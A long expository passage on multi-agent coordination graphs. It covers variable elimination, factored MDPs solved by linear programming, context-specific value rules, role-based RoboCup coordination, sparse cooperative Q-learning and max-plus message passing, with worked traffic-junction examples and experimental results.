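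Some graphs, though, have no good elimination order. Consider a street grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns of junctions, each sharing a payoff with its nearest neighbours. No junction has more than four neighbours, but the grid's induced width is $k$. Sweeping across the grid one junction at a time achieves this width, because the boundary between the removed part and the rest always contains about $k$ junctions. With two actions per junction, a 10-by-10 grid needs tables of 1,024 entries, which is easy, but a 30-by-30 grid needs tables of more than a billion. Montanari and Martelli (1972), in *Nonserial dynamic programming*, had already studied the best order for rectangular lattices. Having few neighbours per agent is therefore not enough to make elimination fast. The graph also has to be thin, meaning that a small group of agents always separates the part already removed from the rest.

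Thick graphs are a problem for any exact method. Suppose each agent joins one of two groups, and each edge has payoff 1 if its two agents are in different groups and 0 otherwise. The best joint action then maximizes the number of edges between the groups. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so finding the best joint action on general graphs is NP-hard too. The difficulty here comes from loops in the graph, whereas in the two-member teams of Tsitsiklis and Athans it came from private observations.

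Elimination often runs out of memory before it takes too long to run. In a 1971 paper, Bertelè and Brioschi reduce the memory needed by a method they call parametrization. They fix the values of a few variables, solve the simpler problem that remains, and repeat for every combination of those values. Their example is a ring of five variables. With four values each, trying all combinations takes 5,120 table look-ups. Ordinary elimination takes 420 and creates tables of 16 entries. Fixing one variable turns the ring into a row, and solving the row four times takes 416 look-ups with no new table larger than four entries. In other cases parametrization takes longer. Bertelè and Brioschi give a six-variable example, with $d$ values per variable, in which removing variables one at a time with one-variable tables takes work of the order $d^4$ instead of $d^3$.

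Variable elimination also yields no joint action until it finishes, which is a problem for a controller with a deadline. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to replace elimination with an approximate message-passing search, which can stop at any time.

### When today's actions change tomorrow's context

So far the context has come from outside, and the agents could do nothing about it. Often they can. A light that stays green too long leaves a queue on the side street for the next decision. The usual model for this is a *Markov decision process*. The context becomes a *state* $x$, and after the team takes joint action $a$, the next state $x'$ occurs with probability $P(x' \mid x, a)$. The team receives a reward $R(x,a)$ at every step and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per step. The *value*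 $V^*(x)$ is the largest expected discounted total obtainable from state $x$, and it satisfies

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \Big[R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,V^*(x')\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the payoff of a single decision. If the team knew $V^*$, it could treat each state as a context, use the expression as $u(x,a)$ and choose the best joint action. This is difficult because $V^*$ has one number for every state, and the expression need not be a sum of local payoffs.

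A *factored* Markov decision process, which Boutilier and colleagues proposed in 1995, describes the state by a list of variables $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The next value of each variable depends on only a few current variables and a few agents' actions, called its *parents*, and the reward is a sum of local rewards. The model is therefore compact, but $V^*$ usually isn't. A machine that fails today may cause its neighbour to fail tomorrow and the neighbour's neighbour the day after, so over a long enough period almost every variable affects every other.

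Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value by a weighted sum of local functions,

$$V(x) = \sum_k w_k h_k(x),$$

where a designer chooses the functions $h_k$, each depending on a few state variables, and the weights $w_k$ remain to be found. The lookahead payoff then splits as well:

$$Q(x,a) = \sum_j R_j(x,a) + \gamma \sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,a), \qquad g_k(x,a) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,h_k(x').$$

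Each $h_k$ depends on only a few variables, so the sum in $g_k$ needs to run only over the next values of those variables. The probabilities of all the others add up to 1. Each $g_k$ therefore depends only on the parents of the variables in $h_k$. This makes $Q$ a factored payoff, which the agents can maximize by elimination in each state they reach.

The standard example is a network of computers, each with an agent that can reboot it. In a simple version from Guestrin's thesis, a machine is either working or dead, and the machines form a ring in which each one affects the next. A rebooted machine works at the next step with probability 1. Otherwise the probability is 0.9 if the machine and the one before it both work, 0.5 if only the machine itself works, 0.09 if only the one before it works, and 0.05 if both are dead. Let $h_i$ equal 1 if machine $i$ works and 0 if not. Then $g_i$ is the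 probability from this list, which depends on the states of two machines and one agent's action. If the designer uses only functions of this kind, and each local reward involves at most one agent's action, no term involves two agents' actions, so the coordination graph has no edges and each agent can choose alone.

Now add a function that equals 1 only if machines 1 and 2 both work, and suppose that these two and the machine before them are all dead. If neither agent reboots, both machines work at the next step with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. If one agent reboots, the probability is 0.05, and if both do, it is 1. The value of each agent's reboot depends on what the other does, so the graph needs an edge between them. If all three machines are working, these probabilities are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the two decisions hardly interact. The edge remains because the graph is the same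 in every state, though later work lets it vary.

The designer's choice of functions thus determines which agents need to communicate. Guestrin and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that impose a communication pattern from the start. However, a poor choice of functions can leave out an edge the team needs. The thesis lists choosing these functions as an open problem.

### Finding the weights with a smaller linear program

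Linear programming finds the best values for a set of variables when the objective and all the constraints are linear. It can solve a Markov decision process by treating each state's value $V(x)$ as a variable. The program minimizes a weighted sum of the $V(x)$, with positive weights, subject to

$$V(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,V(x') \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and joint action } a.$$

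Any function that satisfies all these constraints is at least as large as $V^*$ in every state, and $V^*$ satisfies them itself, so the minimum is $V^*$.

Putting $\sum_k w_k h_k$ in place of $V$ leaves only the weights as variables but keeps all the constraints. In a version of the computer problem with a single administrator who can reboot one machine per step, $m$ machines give $(m+1)\,2^m$ constraints, about 142 billion for 32 machines. To get rid of them, Guestrin and colleagues first replace the whole set by one condition:

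$$0 \ge \max_{x,a}\Big[R(x,a) + \sum_k w_k\big(\gamma\, g_k(x,a) - h_k(x)\big)\Big].$$

The brackets contain a sum of local functions, and the maximum is taken over state variables and actions together. If the weights were known, variable elimination could compute this maximum directly by treating each state variable as another agent. But the weights are unknowns of the linear program, so the entries of the elimination tables can't be computed in advance. Instead, each entry becomes a variable of the program, and each maximization becomes a set of inequalities.

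The junctions show how. Suppose a program needs a number $\varphi$ at least as large as every total $u_{12} + u_{23}$. Stated directly, that is eight constraints. Following the elimination, it becomes

- $e_3(a_2) \ge u_{23}(a_2,a_3)$ for each pair of actions, four constraints;
- $e_2(a_1) \ge u_{12}(a_1,a_2) + e_3(a_2)$ for each pair, another four;
- $\varphi \ge e_2(a_1)$ for each action of junction 1, the last two.

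Chaining these together gives $\varphi \ge e_2(\text{M}) \ge u_{12}(\text{M},\text{M}) + e_3(\text{M}) \ge u_{12}(\text{M},\text{M}) + u_{23}(\text{M},\text{M})$, and likewise for the other seven totals. Conversely, if $\varphi$ is at least the largest total, setting $e_2$ and $e_3$ to their true values satisfies every line, so the two versions are equivalent. The version with the extra variables has ten constraints instead of eight for three junctions, but for a row of 100 agents with two actions each, it has 398 instead of about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

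The reduced program gives exactly the same weights as the full one. Its size depends on the induced width of a graph that contains the state variables as well as the agents, and this width can be much larger than that of the coordination graph the agents use when they act. The reduction does not lower the error from approximating $V^*$. According to the 2001 paper, there is in general no guarantee about the quality of that approximation, though it cites work by de Farias and Van Roy that bounds the error relative to the best approximation the chosen functions allow.

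### What the experiments found

Guestrin and colleagues first tested the linear program on the single-administrator problem, with up to 32 machines in a ring and therefore more than four billion states. They compared it with their earlier method, approximate policy iteration, which solves a new linear program in every round. With one function per machine, the earlier method found slightly better policies for some sizes. But the new method was so much faster that it could use functions of three consecutive machines and still finish sooner, and these richer functions gave much better policies.

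In the multiagent version, each machine has its own agent. Each machine has nine possible states, since it can be good, faulty or dead, and can be idle, be loaded with a process or have just finished one. The team earns 1 for every process that finishes. Faulty machines take longer to finish a process. A dead machine loses its process and makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Rebooting restores a machine but loses its process. With 30 machines there are more than $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions. The tests used a discount factor of 0.95 and two sets of functions. The "single" set has functions of one machine's status or load, and the "pair" set adds functions of the statuses of neighbouring machines.

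For a given network shape and set of functions, the induced width stays fixed as the network grows, so the running time should grow slowly. The 2001 paper reports linear growth, while the thesis, which used a new implementation, reports quadratic growth. Both are much slower than the exponential growth in the running time of an exact solution.

In the thesis, the true optimum could also be computed for up to three machines. The table gives the value per agent when all machines start out working.

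| Policy | One machine | Two machines | Three machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.27 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Single functions | 4.36 ± 0.18 | 4.27 ± 0.20 | 3.96 ± 0.24 |
| Pair functions | 4.36 ± 0.18 | 4.28 ± 0.21 | 4.16 ± 0.16 |

No policy can beat the optimum, so the estimates above it are due to chance in the 20 simulated runs behind each one. The approximate policies are therefore close to optimal at these sizes, but 20 runs are too few to rank the two sets of functions. For larger networks, the policies came near an upper limit computed as if machines could not harm their neighbours.

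Guestrin and colleagues mainly compared their linear program with two 1999 methods by Schneider and colleagues, in which each agent learns its own value function. To make the agents less short-sighted, one method adds neighbours' rewards to what an agent learns from, and the other adds neighbours' estimated values. Guestrin and colleagues ran both methods for 10,000 learning steps on a star network and on a "ring of rings". The linear program with single functions earned significantly more than either method on both networks. Pair functions, which they could run only on the star, did better still and produced a sensible policy. The agent at the central server reboots as soon as the server becomes faulty, even in the middle of a process, while the other agents wait until their process finishes or their machine dies.

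Neither side communicates while acting, so Guestrin and colleagues call the comparison with single functions fair, but the two sides did not start with the same information. The linear program had the exact transition probabilities, while the reward-sharing agents had to learn from experience. Those agents also observed only their own machine, while an agent using single functions takes into account the status of the machines that affect it. The results show that planning with a known local model beats learning by sharing rewards on this problem, but not how much of the gap comes from the factored value function and how much from knowing the model.

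The thesis also tests how much elimination contributes by comparing its exact reduction of the constraint set with sampling a manageable number of constraints and ignoring the rest. Both methods used the same functions and had the same running time. They did equally well on small networks, but as the network grew, the policies from sampled constraints got worse while those from the exact reduction kept their value. On larger networks, the exact reduction with single functions even beat sampling with pair functions, which took longer to run. Guestrin sampled from a uniform distribution and notes that a better-chosen one might have narrowed the gap.

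The method reached its limit on the ring of rings, where the 2001 paper has no result for pair functions because the induced width of the linear program was too large.

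## Coordination that depends on the state (2002 to 2004)

In the computer network, the agents for machines 1 and 2 stay connected in the coordination graph even when their decisions hardly interact, because a table has the same scope in every state. In *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller (2002) replaced the tables with *value rules*. A value rule adds a number to the team's payoff when certain state variables and actions take given values, and nothing otherwise. For example, a rule might subtract 1,000 if two robots face each other in a narrow hallway and both move forward. When the robots are elsewhere, the rule has no effect, and they can act separately unless another rule involves both.

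A *context-specific coordination graph* has an edge between two agents only if some rule that applies in the current state involves both their actions, so the graph can change from one decision to the next.

### The junctions as rules

Suppose the context at the three junctions can take a third value, meaning that the road between junctions 1 and 2 is closed. No main-road traffic then passes between them, so their signals don't need to be coordinated. Ten rules describe the payoff.

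| Rule | Context | Actions | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | road open | junctions 1 and 2 on MM | 2 |
| 2 | road open | junctions 1 and 2 on MS | 1 |
| 3 | road open | junctions 1 and 2 on SM | 1 |
| 4 | road open | junctions 1 and 2 on SS | 2 |
| 5 | road open, rush hour | junctions 1 and 2 on MM | 3 |
| 6 | road open, quiet hours | junctions 1 and 2 on SS | 1 |
| 7 | any | junctions 2 and 3 on MM | 3 |
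| 8 | any | junctions 2 and 3 on SM | 2 |
| 9 | any | junctions 2 and 3 on SS | 4 |
| 10 | road closed | junction 1 on S | 1 |

The values of all the rules that apply are added together. In rush hour, MM at junctions 1 and 2 earns 2 from rule 1 and 3 from rule 5, which gives the 5 in the original table. A combination that earns 0, such as MS at junctions 2 and 3, needs no rule. Rule 10 is new and reflects the side-street traffic that junction 1 still serves during a closure.

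The agents first discard every rule whose context doesn't hold, which in rush hour means rules 6 and 10. Junction 3 collects the rules that mention its action (7, 8 and 9) and replaces them with two new rules, one adding 3 if junction 2 shows M and the other adding 4 if it shows S. Junction 2 combines these with rules 1 to 5, and elimination continues as it did with tables, ending with the joint action MMM.

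When the road is closed, only rules 7 to 10 remain. Junction 3 sends the same two new rules, but junction 2 now has nothing to add to them and no other junction to consult, so it chooses S. Junction 1 chooses S because of rule 10. The team earns 5 using two messages, one from junction 3 to junction 2 and one back, compared with four when the road is open.

### Eliminating an agent from a list of rules

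The rules an agent collects generally overlap only partly, so the agent has to combine and split them before it can maximize. If one rule adds 4 when agent 1 chooses M, and another adds 5 when agents 1 and 3 both choose M, the agent replaces them with a rule worth 9 for the case where both apply and a rule worth 4 for the case where agent 1 chooses M and agent 3 chooses S. It also adds a rule worth 0 for each of its own actions, so that every action has a value. Without these, a robot whose only rule is the 1,000-point penalty would have nothing to compare the penalty with. The agent then finds its best action for each situation the other agents might create, splitting conditions further where necessary, and passes on the resulting rules.

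Kok and Vlassis (2004), in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, work through an example with four agents and two actions each, here labelled 0 and 1. A rule that links agents 3 and 4 doesn't apply in the current state, so agent 4 drops out of the graph. Agent 3 is left with two rules, one that adds 5 if agents 2 and 3 both choose 1, and one that adds 4 if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 3 chooses 0. The payoff from agent 3's best reply can therefore be written as two rules instead of a table with four entries. It is 5 if agent 2 chooses 1, whatever agent 1 does, and 4 if agent 2 chooses 0 and agent 1 chooses 1.

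Sometimes an edge disappears because of the payoff values. In an example from Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, one rule adds 5 if agents 1 and 2 both act, and another adds 1 if agent 2 acts while agents 1 and 3 do not. With tables, eliminating agent 1 would create a new table over agents 2 and 3, and therefore an edge between them. With rules, agent 1 finds that acting earns 5 whenever agent 2 acts, while not acting earns at most 1. Agent 1 therefore always acts, and the only new rule adds 5 if agent 2 acts, regardless of what agent 3 does. If the second rule added 7 instead of 1, agent 1's best choice would depend on agent 3, and agents 2 and 3 would become neighbours.

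Rules are also easy to change one at a time. If the floor of a room turns out to be too weak for two robots, a designer can add a rule that penalizes both entering it. Guestrin and colleagues also suggest dropping rules with small values when this makes the graph much sparser. For a single decision, dropping a rule worth $v$ lowers the payoff of the chosen joint action by at most $|v|$, since it changes no joint action's total payoff by more than that.

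### When rules beat tables

The number of rules that elimination generates never exceeds the bound for tables, and it can be exponentially smaller. But comparing and splitting rules takes longer than looking up table entries, so rules save time only where many interactions depend on the state.

Guestrin and colleagues tested this on a version of the computer network problem in which each machine receives packets from one randomly chosen neighbour at every step, and only that neighbour can affect it. They also wrote the transition probabilities as rules, and built the reduced linear program by rule elimination. On a ring with traffic in both directions, the rules gave considerably fewer constraints than tables did, but the program took about twice as long to run. Results were similar on a ring with traffic in one direction.

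On a "reverse star", however, in which every machine can send packets to machine 1, the running time grew exponentially with the number of machines for tables but only quadratically for rules. With ten machines, for each combination of machine 1's own status and reboot decision, a table needs 177,147 entries to cover nine possible senders and $3^9 = 19{,}683$ combinations of the other machines' statuses. Only 27 rules are needed, because once the sender is known, only the sender's status matters. These experiments measured planning time, and tables and rules that describe the same functions lead to equally good policies.

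### Football players with roles

Rules need conditions that are either true or false, but a robot's surroundings vary continuously. Kok, Spaan and Vlassis, at the University of Amsterdam, dealt with this by giving each robot a *role* and writing rules about roles. They developed the method for the simulation league of RoboCup, an international robot football competition. In that league, a separate program controls each player.

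Kok, Spaan and Vlassis (2005) set out the procedure in *Non-communicative multi-robot coordination in dynamic environments*. The ten outfield players fill an ordered list of roles: one active player, two receivers and seven passive players. Each player has a score, called a potential, for each role, and the role goes to the highest-scoring player who doesn't yet have a role. The potential for the active role is one divided by the time the player would need to reach the ball. The potential for receiving is higher near the opponent's goal, with a bonus for players within 28 metres of the ball. The active player becomes a passer if it can already kick the ball and an interceptor if it can't.

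Nine general rules then define the team's strategy. Intercepting the ball adds 10 to the payoff, and so does shooting from in front of goal. A pass adds between 5 and 7, depending on how close to the opponent's goal it arrives, but only if no opponent blocks it and the receiver moves to meet it. Dribbling forward adds 2 and clearing the ball adds 0.1. A passive player can only move to its usual position, so it has no edges. Filling in every player and direction turns the nine rules into 204, of which about 26 applied on average when a receiver had to choose its action.

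In one example, player 1 has the ball and can pass to player 2, who runs south to collect it. This is worth 6. Player 3 can add 5 by running north-west to be ready for player 2's next pass. Eliminating player 1 gives three rules: 11 if players 2 and 3 both make their runs, 6 if only player 2 does, and 2 (for dribbling) if player 2 does not. The players therefore choose the option worth 11, in which player 3 starts running before player 2 has the ball.

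In the simulator, a player can talk to only one teammate at a time, so each player runs the whole elimination itself and breaks ties by a shared ranking of actions. Every player in a connected part of the graph must also know the same rules and the relevant part of the state. Kok and colleagues let each player choose its own order of elimination, on the grounds that the order affects only speed. This is safe when there is a single best joint action, but when several are tied, the players can choose actions that don't fit together. Suppose two robots earn 1 if exactly one of them goes through a door, and both rank "go" ahead of "wait". If each robot eliminates the other first and then breaks the tie in its own action, both go and earn nothing. A shared elimination order prevents this.

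To see what coordination added, the team played against a copy of itself that lacked the rules for anticipating passes. In the copy, a receiver started to move only after it saw the ball change speed. *Multi-robot decision making using coordination graphs*, by Kok, Spaan and Vlassis, reports the results of a first version, and the 2005 article reports those of a later one.

| Ten matches, with against without coordination | First version | Later version |
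|---|---|---|
| Wins, draws and losses with coordination | 5, 3, 2 | 8, 1, 1 |
| Average score | 0.9 to 0.2 | 5.2 to 2.6 |
| Successful passes | 82.7% against 64.6% | 94.6% against 79.8% |

Ten matches is a small sample, particularly for the first version, but its passing figures come from more than 1,400 passes on each side. They are also the most direct measure, because all the rules that differed were about passing.

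In competition, a player had about 10 milliseconds to run elimination, which took an average of 35 for a receiver and 49 for the active player on a 1.5 GHz computer, with a wide spread. Kok and colleagues therefore kept only the highest-valued option for each general rule and possible receiver. Players could also see only part of the field, so they turned their heads towards their neighbours in the graph, because the decision depended on those neighbours' positions. The team won the 2003 world championship, for which 46 teams had qualified, scoring 177 goals and conceding 6 in 16 matches. Winning also depends on other things, such as how well players kick and intercept, so the matches against the copy are better evidence for the method.

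### Learning the numbers

People had set all the values in the football rules from their knowledge of the game. Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, showed how agents could instead learn local payoffs from experience, without a model of how the state changes. The method starts from Q-learning, a standard way for a single agent to learn the long-run value $Q(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $x$. Here $Q$ is a sum of local functions $Q_j$, each with adjustable weights $w_j$. After the team takes joint action $a$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $x'$, the error in its estimate is

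$$\Delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a).$$

Variable elimination finds the maximum, and the agents can add up the local values for $Q(x,a)$ by passing messages along the same graph. Each agent then changes its own weights by

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\,\Delta\,\nabla_{w_j} Q_j(x,a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla_{w_j} Q_j$ measures how the local value responds to each weight. An agent needs to know $\Delta$ but nothing about the form of the other agents' functions, so one agent could use a neural network and another a table. As with most Q-learning that approximates values in this way, Guestrin and colleagues could give no guarantee that the weights would settle.

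They also adapted least-squares policy iteration, which learns from a stored collection of transitions. Each $Q_j$ is now a weighted sum of fixed functions, and $\phi(x,a)$ lists the values of all these functions. For the current policy $\pi$, the method computes the weights by solving the linear system $Aw = b$, where

$$A = \sum \phi(x,a)\big(\phi(x,a) - \gamma\,\phi(x',\pi(x'))\big)^{\top}, \qquad b = \sum \phi(x,a)\,r,$$

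and both sums run over the stored transitions. The new weights define a new policy, and the method repeats the calculation with the same data. The joint action $\pi(x')$ is the best one under the latest weights, so elimination finds it for each stored state. In the experiments, this combination produced effective policies.

### Learning jointly only in listed states

Kok and Vlassis combined learning with value rules. In their method, Sparse Cooperative Q-learning, a designer lists the conditions under which agents must coordinate, and the agents learn the value of each rule. Each agent $i$ receives its own reward $R_i$, and the value of a rule that involves $n_j$ agents counts equally towards each of them. Agent $i$'s share $Q_i$ is thus the sum of $v_j/n_j$ over the rules that apply and involve it, where $v_j$ is the value of rule $j$. After each step, every rule that applied changes by

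$$v_j \leftarrow v_j + \alpha \sum_{i \in j} \big[R_i + \gamma\,Q_i(x',a^*) - Q_i(x,a)\big],$$

where the sum covers the agents in the rule and $a^*$ is the best joint action in the next state, found by elimination.

This update uses only the errors of the agents in the rule, whereas Coordinated Reinforcement Learning gives every agent the same team-wide error. Suppose the junctions face the same decision repeatedly, with no future effects to consider. They estimate that in rush hour MMM earns 5 from a rule for junctions 1 and 2 and 3 from a rule for junctions 2 and 3, so their shares are 2.5, 4 and 1.5. One day an accident lowers junction 1's reward by 2, while the others receive what they expected. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the team-wide error lowers both rules by 0.6. The update by Kok and Vlassis lowers only the rule that involves junction 1. If the accident had reduced junction 2's reward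 instead, both rules would have fallen, because junction 2 belongs to both. The advantage depends on each agent observing its own reward.

The test was a pursuit game in which two predators try to catch one prey on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges join. Each predator can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. They succeed if both stand next to the prey and exactly one moves onto it, and each then receives a reward of 37.5. The penalty is 50 for a collision between predators, 5 for a move onto the prey without support, and 0.5 for any other step. After a collision or an unsupported move, the predators restart from random positions.

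The predators can occupy 99 × 98 = 9,702 pairs of positions relative to the prey. Kok and Vlassis had the predators coordinate if they were within two cells of each other or both within two cells of the prey, which covers 1,248 of the pairs. In those states the method learns a value for each of the 25 joint actions. Elsewhere each predator considers only its own position and five actions. The method therefore stores 1,248 × 25 = 31,200 joint values and 495 individual values per predator. Kok and Vlassis compared it with predators that learn independently, a learner that treats every joint action as a single action in every state, and a policy they wrote by hand. The table gives average capture times after 500,000 episodes of learning.

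| Method | Steps to capture | Values to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 16.86 | 97,020 |
| Hand-written policy | 14.43 | none |
| Sparse Cooperative Q-learning | 13.14 | 32,190 |
| Joint learner | 12.87 | 242,550 |

The sparse method came within about 2% of the joint learner's capture time using 13% as many values, and it improved faster early in training. Kok and Vlassis think the gap remains because some longer-range coordination also helps. Independent learners never settled on a policy. When a predator moves onto the prey, it may capture it or be penalized, depending on what its partner does, but an independent learner records both results under the same entry.

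The saving came partly from treating the actions of distant predators separately and partly from the designers' judgment that distant predators could also ignore each other's positions. With only the first simplification, the method would have needed 115,740 values, more than twice as many as it used.

Kok and Vlassis, not the agents, decided that two cells was close enough to matter, just as someone had to decide which football roles could pass to each other. More training cannot make up for an omitted condition, because agents with no joint rule for a state cannot learn joint values there. Kok and Vlassis left the automatic discovery of such conditions to future work, and researchers later trained neural networks to infer the graph.

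## Message passing when exact search is too slow (2004 to 2021)

The football players of Kok and colleagues had about 10 milliseconds to choose a joint action, but exact search took several times as long. In 2004 the Amsterdam group proposed an approximate search called *max-plus*, which Kok and Vlassis tested at length in 2006. Each agent repeatedly sends each neighbour one number for every action the neighbour could take, without any agents being removed from the graph or edges being added. The team can stop at any time and act on the numbers it has.

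### Adding up what the neighbours send

Suppose the agents have observed the context, so that only actions remain in the tables. The team's payoff is a sum of individual payoffs $u_i(a_i)$ and pairwise payoffs $u_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$. All messages start at zero. Agent $i$ then sends its neighbour $j$ the message

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = c_{ij} + \max_{a_i}\Big[u_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + u_i(a_i) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big],$$

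where the sum covers all of $i$'s neighbours except $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is a constant that can be zero for now. Write $\Gamma(i)$ for the set of all $i$'s neighbours. The message estimates the most that agent $i$, and the part of the graph behind it, can earn for each action of agent $j$. An agent scores its own actions by adding up everything it has received,

$$g_i(a_i) = u_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \in \Gamma(i)} \mu_{ji}(a_i),$$

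and chooses the action with the highest score.

In the three-junction rush-hour example, junctions 1 and 3 have one neighbour each, so they can send their final messages immediately. Junction 2 sends its message to each of them after receiving the other's.

| Message | Value if the receiver shows M | Value if the receiver shows S |
|---|---|---|
| Junction 3 to junction 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Junction 1 to junction 2 | 5 | 2 |
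| Junction 2 to junction 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Junction 2 to junction 3 | 8 | 6 |

Junction 2 scores M at 5 + 3 = 8 and S at 2 + 4 = 6. These are the totals of MMM and SSS, the best joint actions when junction 2 chooses M and S respectively, and exact search compares the same two totals. Junctions 1 and 3 get the same scores, so all three choose M. Elimination also needs four messages, but two of them carry choices back, whereas in message passing each junction works out its own action.

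When the coordination graph is a tree, the messages stop changing after a finite number of rounds, and an agent's score for an action is then the largest total payoff the team can get if that agent takes the action. If there is only one best joint action, the agents find it by each choosing their highest-scoring action. If there are several, the agents must announce their choices in an agreed order.

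Max-plus comes from belief propagation, a method that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s for reasoning about networks of uncertain quantities. A *graphical model* gives each combination of values a probability proportional to a product of local factors. If the factors are $e^{u_i}$ and $e^{u_{ij}}$, the probability of a joint action is proportional to $e^{u(a)}$, so the most probable joint action is the one with the highest payoff. The max-product algorithm searches for the most probable combination by passing messages, and taking logarithms turns its products into the sums used in max-plus.

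Computing a message takes only $d^2$ sums if each agent has $d$ actions, regardless of how many neighbours the sender has. In the 30-by-30 street grid with two actions per junction, one round of messages over all 1,740 edges takes 13,920 sums, whereas elimination needs tables with more than a billion entries.

### When messages return to their sender

The guarantee does not hold for graphs with loops, such as the grid. Suppose the road authority adds a payoff of 1 whenever junctions 1 and 3 show the same light, which turns the row into a triangle. In rush hour MMM is still best, now with a total of 9, and SSS earns 7.

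Messages travel from junction 1 to 2, then to 3 and back to 1. Junction 1 sends 5 for M and 2 for S, junction 2 sends 8 and 6, and junction 3 sends 9 and 8. The 9 that reaches junction 1 includes the 5 that junction 1 sent, but junction 1 treats it all as payoff from elsewhere and adds it to its next message, which is 14 and 10. Junction 1 receives 18 and 17 after the second lap, and 27 and 26 after the third.

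The usual remedy for this growth is *normalisation*, in which the sender uses the constant $c_{ij}$ to subtract the average of the message's values. Junction 3's message to junction 1 is then 0.5 and −0.5 on every lap. The messages in the other direction also settle, and all three junctions choose M. Each scores M above S by 4, although the best totals differ by only 2, so the double counting exaggerates M's advantage but doesn't change the decision.

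On a graph with a cycle, message passing sometimes never settles. Suppose three agents in a triangle each choose red or blue. The team earns 1 for every pair with different colours, plus 0.1 if agent 1 is red. Each edge reverses a colour preference, so after three edges agent 1's preference for red returns as a preference for blue. It returns from both directions and outweighs the original 0.1, so agent 1 switches to blue. The next time around, agent 1's own preference for red cancels the preference for blue it received from each neighbour, so no preference returns and agent 1 switches back to red, and the two steps repeat forever.

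*Damping* reduces such swings by sending a weighted average of the old message and the new one. *Convex Combination Belief Propagation Algorithms* (2021) reports that damping often stops messages from oscillating. *Deep Attentive Belief Propagation* (2022) reports that a suitable weight can greatly improve both the chance of convergence and the quality of the result. However, messages can converge without identifying the best action. In the colour example, weighting the old and new messages equally makes them settle at values that give agent 1 the same score for both colours, although red is better by 0.1.

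Kok and Vlassis's *anytime* max-plus adds a safeguard that works whether or not the messages settle. The team occasionally computes the total payoff of its current joint action and keeps the best joint action found so far. A central computer can simply add up the payoffs. If there is no central computer, the agents agree in advance on a tree that connects them all. When one agent believes a check is worthwhile, the agents fix their actions and pass their payoffs up the tree, and the root sends the total back down.

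### The comparison with exact search

Kok and Vlassis compared max-plus with variable elimination on 3,000 random graphs of 15 agents, with between 8 and 37 edges. They drew the payoffs at random and ran 100 rounds of messages every time. With five actions per agent, there are about 30 billion joint actions.

Elimination was faster than max-plus on graphs where agents had fewer than 2.5 neighbours on average. As density increased further, elimination's running time grew exponentially, while that of max-plus grew linearly. The table gives the average times for graphs with about five neighbours per agent.

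| Actions per agent | Variable elimination | Max-plus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.8 seconds | 0.010 seconds |
| 10 | 339.8 seconds | 0.032 seconds |

The second row understates the difference because the average covers only the graphs that elimination could finish. With ten actions, elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 graphs with more than four neighbours per agent.

On graphs with fewer than two neighbours per agent, plain max-plus matched the optimal payoff within a few rounds. On denser graphs its payoff fell, and individual runs swung between good and bad joint actions. Anytime max-plus came close to the optimum at every density, though it needed more rounds on denser graphs. Plain max-plus had therefore been finding good joint actions and then losing them. The ten-action results exclude the hardest graphs, because elimination gave no result there and so there was no optimum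 to compare with.

### Learned payoffs: one table per agent or one per pair

Fast search helps little if the payoff tables are too large to learn. Sparse Cooperative Q-learning, the 2004 method with value rules, gave each agent its own share of the team's value. The 2006 article compares two ways to divide that value when the graph is fixed.

In the *agent-based* split, agent $i$ has a table $Q_i$ over its own action and those of all its neighbours. With four actions and five neighbours, that is $4^6 = 4{,}096$ entries per state. In the *edge-based* split, each pair of neighbours has a table $Q_{ij}$ with 16 entries per state, so the total number of entries grows in proportion to the number of edges. Max-plus can search these tables directly because they are pairwise.

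The difficulty with pairwise tables is that each agent $i$ receives a single reward $R_i$, which may come from several edges. One solution, the *edge update*, divides the reward equally among the agent's edges:

$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha\Big[\frac{R_i}{|\Gamma(i)|} + \frac{R_j}{|\Gamma(j)|} + \gamma\,Q_{ij}(x',a^*) - Q_{ij}\Big].$$

Here $|\Gamma(i)|$ is the number of $i$'s neighbours, $x'$ is the next state and $a^*$ is the best joint action there. The other solution, the *agent update*, first adds up half of each table the agent shares, $Q_i = \tfrac12\sum_j Q_{ij}$. It then compares this sum with the agent's reward and divides the error, instead of the reward, among the edges:

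$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha\sum_{k\in\{i,j\}}\frac{R_k + \gamma\,Q_k(x',a^*) - Q_k}{|\Gamma(k)|}.$$

The edge update and the agent update give different estimates for the junctions. Suppose the junctions repeat MMM in rush hour, with no later states to consider, and each receives half of every payoff it takes part in. Junctions 1, 2 and 3 then receive 2.5, 4 and 1.5. The edge update gives half of junction 2's 4 to each of its edges, so the estimate is 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 for junctions 1 and 2, and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for junctions 2 and 3. The total of 8 is right, but the true payoffs are 5 and 3, so the estimate for junctions 1 and 2 partly depends on junction 3. The agent update keeps changing the estimates until all three junctions' sums match their rewards, and only 5 and 3 satisfy that.

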